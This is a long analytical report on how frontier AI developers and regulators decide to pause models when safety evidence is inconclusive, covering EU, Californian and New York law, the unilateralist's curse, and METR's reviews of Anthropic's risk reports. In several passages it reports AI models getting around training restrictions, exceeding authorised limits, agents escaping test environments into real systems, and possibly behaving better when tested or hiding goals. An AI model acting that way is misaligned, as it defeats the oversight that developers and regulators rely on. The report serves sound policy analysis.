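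Two of OpenAI's decisions that month went further than a temporary pause in training. It abandoned the model that had got around the restrictions, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is probably the best example of OpenAI giving up a product launch because of its own test results, but outsiders can't see how bad the results were or what would have been good enough.

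### Anthropic delays its next model

On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights better against theft. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns general abilities from a very large dataset. The run had not been due to start until November, so Anthropic postponed it rather than halting it, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the delay as a halt.

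Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic would use it to improve the model's alignment as well as its security. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

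Anthropic is using the pause to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges in his notes that they will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

He announced two other measures in the essay. One is a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on the resulting "costly delays". The hold did not affect Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which had come out on 9 November.

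Under the other measure, when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research intended to make later ones more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait much longer.

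The 14-day rule is the only one of these stops that applies by default, without anyone having to find a problem first. It also expires whatever the tests show, so if staff are still unsure about a model on the fifteenth day, the rule no longer stops them from using it to build the next one.

### Will developers bear a cost for safety?

Supporters of self-regulation can point to sacrifices developers have made. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It later wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit (2026). Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it by stopping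 for that long.

The companies made these estimates themselves and have an interest in making the sacrifice look large. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The prospectus is better evidence because a company that misleads investors risks legal action. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which doubts most of the story, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

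Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned by the delay or even liked it. The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, and the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

A stop can also bring a company benefits that offset some of its losses. Fortune (2026) observed in September that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while being careful not to slow down so much that customers left. Amodei says that Anthropic's responsible practices help it recruit, and that rivals copy them for that reason. The stops can still be sincere, but this suggests that they will tend to last about as long as a company can afford.

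Anthropic may not slow down much on its own. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. In his account, the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The delay to pretraining shows that Anthropic will slow down a little on its own, but its business plan gives it strong reasons to keep any delay short.

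Developers will pause some of their training for several weeks, and Anthropic accepted about four months without a release. But the August and September pauses mostly concerned containment problems that engineers can repair: leaky sandboxes, weak filters and gaps in monitoring. Those pauses end when the repairs are done. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, there may be nothing to repair, and the wait for better evidence could last much longer. OpenAI's hold on its largest run came closest to that situation, and it ended within weeks.

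### Who chose the moment, and who could check?

In each of these cases, the developer decided when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. Many of the stops followed an incident, though this is truer of OpenAI than of Anthropic, which held back Mythos, postponed pretraining and adopted the 14-day wait without being prompted by one. A stop is much easier to justify after an incident than after inconclusive test results, so a company's behaviour after a break-in is a poor guide to how it would respond to an ambiguous evaluation.

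Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that promise, his company continues until it is convinced of the danger. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong.

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case that outsiders cannot verify such pauses. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The newsletter finds the same weakness in the 14-day rule. Anthropic draws the line between capability research and exempt safety work, and Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

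The objection is strong for the stops as they happened, but it doesn't apply to voluntary stops in general. Someone with access to a company's training schedule and computing logs could confirm fairly easily whether a large run had started. Judging whether research counts as safety work would be harder, since better monitoring or more reliable behaviour can also make a model more useful. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could make that judgement.

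Both companies have promised to admit such evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has given them the full access an employee has, mainly because of trade secrets. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but it was studying how fast the company's research was progressing, and it left before the postponed run's original start date.

Anthropic treats its own pauses differently from a coordinated slowdown. In its August post, it wrote that pacing across the industry should be "legible and verifiable", but it described pacing within a company only as a series of decisions to put safety before speed. That may be reasonable if a pause is meant to fix the company's own systems, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would need proof of the pause.

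Rival developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's wider pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model or had already delayed it. The count of four comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is a repost and not a strong source. It also reports Google's claim that the last of the four ranked first on an index of coding agents.

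On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Better testing cannot fill this gap in a developer's knowledge. OpenAI may understand its own model better than any regulator could, but whether a stop makes the world safer also depends on who continues and how careful they are. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already asked the US government, in an open letter reported by Fortune, to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary.

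## What does the law require when the evidence is inconclusive?

The European Union probably has the most detailed legal rules on this question. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are among the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the central duty, as worded in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from the model's development, sale or use. The word "possible" suggests that the duty begins before anyone has proved a danger, but the article doesn't specify when a developer must stop.

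Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted its chapter on safety and security. According to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the code is a guide to showing compliance, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

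### How a developer decides under the Code

Commitment 4, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with the decision to go on or stop. It works in this order:

1. The developer defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. It must base them on capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. It also has to explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.
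2. It compares its evidence with the tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for possible errors in the assessment, for later improvements in the model and for safeguards that people might get around (Measure 4.1).
3. It determines whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. It proceeds with development, release or use only if the answer is yes. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, hold back or withdraw the model as necessary, and then assess the risk again (Measure 4.2).
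5. It explains the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (Measure 7.2).

On paper, this makes stopping the default, because a developer that can't conclude that the risk is acceptable may not proceed. That is close to a rule-out standard. In practice, a lot depends on the tiers and the margin, and the developer chooses both. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be or how confident the developer must be.

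The biology trial, for example, could rule out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. A developer could set its tier at either level and satisfy the Code if it justified the choice well enough. Even the stricter tier would not necessarily delay a release, because a developer that reaches it can add safeguards and then judge the remaining risk acceptable.

A harder case is Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, in which Mythos 5.1 reached the score for one of the company's own tiers, but the test had become too easy. The Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation. Since the margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, there is a good argument for treating the tier as reached. However, the Code's examples of such weaknesses are mostly errors that make a model look safer than it is, such as failing to draw out everything it can do, whereas the easy test probably made Mythos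 5.1 look more dangerous than it is. A developer could decide either way without clearly breaking the Code.

The rules are also looser during development. A developer must complete the full assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. Until then, it can rely largely on what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which don't have to meet the standards for full ones. The promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable still applies while the developer is training the model, but the developer can judge the risk on much weaker evidence.

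### What the AI Office gets to see

In its report to the AI Office, the developer must justify the decision in detail, including the safety margin, name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office also receives the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is much more than the two success rates a regulator might have seen in a summary of the biology trial.

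The Code does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The developer must state in its framework whether governments influence its decisions to proceed, but it can state that they do not.

A developer has to revisit its decision. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months. It must also update the report if something seriously undermines the earlier justification, such as an accident, a near miss or evidence that a test was less valid than it seemed. The later work on the biology trial found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back, which looks like evidence of this kind for a developer that had relied on the trial. The developer has to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and the Code does not generally require it to withdraw the model in the meantime.

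### What the precautionary principle adds

In EU law, the precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious possible danger before the science is settled. In a recital (an introductory clause) of the Code, signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

The recital's only practical conclusion from this is that developers should take account of where adoption and research seem to be heading when they identify risks. A developer therefore can't ignore a risk just because today's model doesn't pose it.

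But the recital does not address what happens when a developer's tests for an identified risk are inconclusive. It leaves open how much uncertainty is too much, who bears the burden of proof, and whether a stop should last until better evidence arrives. Recitals can guide how commitments are interpreted, but they are not commitments themselves. Another recital requires measures to be proportionate to the risk, which a developer could cite against a long stop.

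The recitals come closest to a rule-out standard when they discuss methods. According to Samwald and colleagues, developers will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. Doubt about a risk is therefore a reason to improve testing and protections, but not by itself a reason to stop.

### Do the rules reach training and internal use?

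Much of the danger in the summer of 2026 came from models in training or under test, and it is unclear how far EU law covers them. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 covers risks from development, and the Code applies throughout a model's life.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico offered a way to reconcile the two. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers dispute this reading. If it prevails, EU law would do little to stop a risky test, because the rules would apply only once containment had failed, although the prospect of a fine might make a developer more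 careful.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are an exception, but not for models with systemic risk. The Act therefore seems to cover a frontier model that a company uses only in-house. However, it defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, so it may not cover a developer that keeps a new model in its California offices.

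### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can test a model if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. To investigate systemic risks, the Commission doesn't have to suspect the developer of breaking any rule. If a developer's own results are inconclusive, the Commission can look for better ones.

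Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to the model's weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have been reluctant to give embedded evaluators this much access voluntarily.

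The European Commission can stop a release in two ways. The slower one is under *Article 93*, which lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request safeguards, but only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article does not set that condition for a withdrawal, which is odd because a withdrawal is the harsher measure. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for it. A serious concern still requires less evidence than proof of danger, so inconclusive test results could be enough if they pointed towards a grave harm.

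The faster way is an interim order under the implementing regulation, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market. The matter must be urgent, there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding (one that holds at first sight) that the developer has infringed the Act. If a developer has tested a model carefully, reported everything, and still can't tell whether the model is dangerous, the risk may be serious enough for an order, but the Commission would have trouble pointing to an infringement. It could much more easily stop a developer that had tested badly or gone ahead without a proper justification.

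The quality of the developer's judgement therefore matters more than the uncertainty itself. The Commission could perhaps argue that no developer can properly call a risk acceptable on such weak evidence, and that going ahead is therefore an infringement. Neither the Act nor the Code clearly rules out this argument, but the Commission has not yet tested it.

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine developers for refusing it access to a model or ignoring a measure it has requested.

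### How it has used these powers

By early December 2026, the European Commission had publicly confirmed only requests for information. In its guidance, the Commission calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

It first used the new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the number of companies at more than 30. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

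The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers don't always know what their agents are doing. If so, a duty to report can't give officials a complete picture, since companies can report only what they have noticed.

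The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

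According to AWP, Virkkunen suggested that talk of extreme danger might be partly marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is a sensible minimum, though it leaves the company to decide whether the system is very dangerous, and a company that isn't sure has no reason to say so.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the act lists. The definition doesn't specify how likely such harm has to be before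 a developer must stop.

Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them, and reviews the results before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also send the state summaries of how it assessed the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

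A developer must also comply with its own framework. The framework may promise to treat a threshold as reached unless tests show otherwise. If the developer then releases a model after an unclear result without the promised safeguards, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. California law can therefore require a developer to stop when the evidence is inconclusive, but only if the developer has written such a rule for itself. The developer can later change the rule, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

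As a side effect, the law gives cautious developers a reason to write less precisely, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. An attorney general would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" a pause, the kind of wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. But the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it harder for a company to present an inconclusive result as reassuring.

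New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text much closer to California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer still writes the criterion and judges whether its model meets it.

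California's legislature had earlier passed a similar prohibition in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut the model down completely and to state in advance the conditions under which they would do so. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

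If SB 1047 had become law, the developer would still have judged first, but the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court and sought an order against the release. The court would then have had to decide whether a risk that nobody could measure was unreasonable. The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, but it didn't specify how much risk of such harm was unreasonable. It would have replaced the developer's criterion with a public one, but left open how to apply it when the evidence was inconclusive.

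### The White House accord

The main federal development was a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The White House called it an accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

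An external auditor could help with some of the problems in the companies' own pauses, for example by confirming when a stop began or ended. But auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures. If a procedure lets the chief executive release a model after an inconclusive test, that release would pass the audit.

### Who is left with the judgement?

Critics often say that current law mostly regulates how developers judge risk but leaves the judgement to them. The table compares the arrangements on the four questions asked at the start. It omits Illinois's SB 315, another state law on frontier models.

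| | Who writes the criterion? | Who judges whether it is met? | What is the default? | Who can enforce a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's requirements | The developer first; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Stopping, unless the developer determines that the risk is acceptable | The Commission, for models on the EU market; lawyers dispute its reach over testing |
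| California, SB 53 | The developer, in a published framework | The developer | Whatever the framework provides | The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, in a published framework | The developer | Whatever the framework provides | The state can seek penalties, as in California |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | The legislature: no "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The developer first, then a court | Unclear: it depends on when uncertainty makes a risk unreasonable | A court, at the attorney general's request |
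| White House accord (voluntary) | No stopping criterion among the reported terms | The company, with an external auditor | Going on | Nobody, legally |

The criticism is right about California and New York. Both states require developers to have a process, describe it truthfully and follow it, but neither sets a level of risk at which developers must stop. The criticism is only partly right about the EU, where the developer also sets the risk tiers and makes the first decision, but the Commission can gather its own evidence and take the model off the market. How much that power matters will depend on how willing the Commission is to use it before something goes wrong.

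The proceedings that Bloomberg describes may not settle this question. They concern agents that broke into real systems, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could win that argument without saying what a developer should do when it has assessed a risk properly and the evidence is still inconclusive.

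## Are developers too optimistic about their own models?

In the EU, California and New York, the developer makes the first judgement about its own model, and often the only one. This matters more if developers tend to overestimate how safe their models are. People who build something may sincerely underrate its risks. Their financial interests may also bias their judgement, whether or not they notice. Even if every developer judges fairly, the one that goes ahead may be the one that underestimated the risk the most.

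### How fair judgements can produce a reckless decision

Suppose five developers are each considering the same step, such as releasing a model with a certain capability, and the step is in fact dangerous. Each developer studies its own evidence and has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%, even though none of them is biased. With ten developers, it would be about 89%.

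*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that can arise when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, at least one of them goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's model, each agent's estimate is the step's true value plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one agent in a group of four does so about half the time. This happens even though all the agents want what is best for everyone, because the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too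 high.

Real developers run similar tests and can read each other's safety reports, so their errors are correlated. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one goes ahead would stay at 20%, so the realistic figure is probably between 20% and 67%. The drawback of shared errors is that when the developers are wrong, they all go ahead and none of them dissents.

The model may also underestimate developers' optimism, because it assumes that their errors average out to zero. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never gain the ability to take a step because they have already judged it a bad idea. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build is less likely to be running a company that builds it. The people left to decide may therefore lean towards optimism before they run any tests.

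A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to its rivals by asking what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest of any developer's, since its decision makes the difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case where the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four.

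This is a reason for a safety margin even when the tests are good, and the margin should grow with the number of developers who could take the same step. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do roughly the opposite by letting each company relax its requirements in response to what its rivals have done. That may be reasonable once the harm is unavoidable, but it means the most optimistic developer can influence the others' decisions.

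Giving the decision to a single body avoids the unilateralist's curse, even if that body is no wiser than the developers. A regulator with the same 20% error rate would wrongly allow the dangerous step 20% of the time instead of 67%. A majority vote among the five developers would allow it only about 6% of the time if their errors were independent.

But the same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five regulators could each block a safe step, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example. They also note that national laws can just move the problem to the level of countries, because the country most optimistic about the step is the most likely to allow it.

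The main objection is that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record seems to support this. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies may have deferred to authority so much that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

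Frontier AI developers don't seem too deferential. They compete for customers and investors, which already pushes them to go ahead. A closer parallel may be another of the paper's examples, the landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

### Sincere belief and the pull of incentives

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, a Shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. The programme eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

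Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure:

- NASA management: 1 in 100,000
- Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines: 1 in 10,000
- Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre: 1 in 300
- An independent engineer who advised NASA: 1 or 2 in 100

The manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate of the risk was about 33 times lower than that of NASA's own engineers. This weakens the argument that developers should decide because they know their models best. However, these are informal estimates from one programme, collected after a disaster. The independent engineer may have overestimated the risk, since no main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, though NASA later improved the engines.

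Feynman found that NASA's safety criteria had loosened over time. The rubber seals in the booster rockets were not meant to erode at all. When hot gas eroded one seal to a third of its radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut to a full radius. Feynman objected that the erosion was a sign that the design had already failed. Aviation practice was to count any crack in an engine's turbine blades as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition none of its engines had ever failed.

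He thought the cause was the launch schedule. When engineers couldn't meet the original criteria in time, people changed the criteria, often with arguments that sounded logical. Anthropic's narrowing of its threshold for automated research looks somewhat similar, although Anthropic published the change and explained why it made it, so outsiders could at least argue with it.

Feynman gave two possible explanations for the managers' figures and did not choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figures, in which case they had hardly been communicating with their engineers.

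Feynman did find one part of NASA where he saw no sign of people gradually fooling themselves. A separate group tested the Shuttle's flight software as a critical customer would, and staff treated any error found at that stage as very serious. An organisation can apparently judge its own work well if it gives some of its staff the job of finding fault.

A study of German banks better separates incentives from sincere belief. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank had to hold against the loan. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital.

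Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates could affect the capital requirements for some of its loans but not others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this to compare banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when a low estimate would reduce the capital requirement and when it would not.

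The banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement. For a typical loan, this cut the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the requirement had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. The estimates that had no effect on capital did not show the same downward bias, so general optimism about borrowers doesn't explain the result.

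The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underreported, which suggests that someone there knew about the risk. Underreporting was worse at banks that were short of capital, and under the version of the rules that gave them more discretion.

This doesn't necessarily mean that staff changed the numbers deliberately. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate for a borrower when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform, so they suggest that the new incentives gradually made the models less accurate. They acknowledge other interpretations, but in the 2022 published version they still conclude that banks "optimized" the rules to lower their requirements.

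The EU's Code of Practice is open to the same problem. A developer chooses its own risk tiers and safety margin, and a lower risk estimate saves it the cost of safeguards or delay. The AI Office can examine the developer's reasoning, but bank supervisors had also examined and approved the banks' models. Those supervisors could check the models against records of past defaults, while the AI Office has no comparable records for catastrophic risks.

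Outside checks may not correct a developer's optimism if the developer chooses and pays the checker. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this problem with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where the law required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. Some audits cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

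The experiment covered 473 plants and randomly put half of them under a new system, with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

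Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a report. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This result from Duflo and colleagues suggests that better incentives can remove much of the bias. It is more hopeful than the earlier psychological research they cite, which suggests that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

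We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply in other industries. Checking was also unusually easy in Gujarat, because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place a couple of weeks later. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that way.

### What outside reviewers have found

The best evidence about AI developers comes from a few cases in which METR reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. In the first, a pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

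Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts the overall conclusion. It also grades the claims behind it, including the four main ones:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
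|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limitations, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

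METR's uncertainty about the third claim also weakens the second, because finding no evidence of bad goals is only reassuring if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it noticed it was being tested. METR had also seen some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Its other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new capabilities.

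At least one error probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic told METR that its own test of how well Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a second task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

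METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's reasoning also resembles an argument Feynman criticised, that a risk must be acceptable because nothing has gone wrong so far. A few uneventful weeks can show that a model doesn't cause frequent disasters, but they are much weaker evidence about rare ones.

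The sharpest disagreement came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

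METR also objected that AI might substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) repeats this objection after accounting for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The objection became important later in the year, when Anthropic told investors that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

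In these reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions but found some of the arguments weaker than Anthropic had made them sound. Anthropic seems to have been overconfident about the evidence, but that doesn't show it underestimated the risk. The later disagreement over how close Anthropic had come to its threshold for automated research was also fairly narrow.

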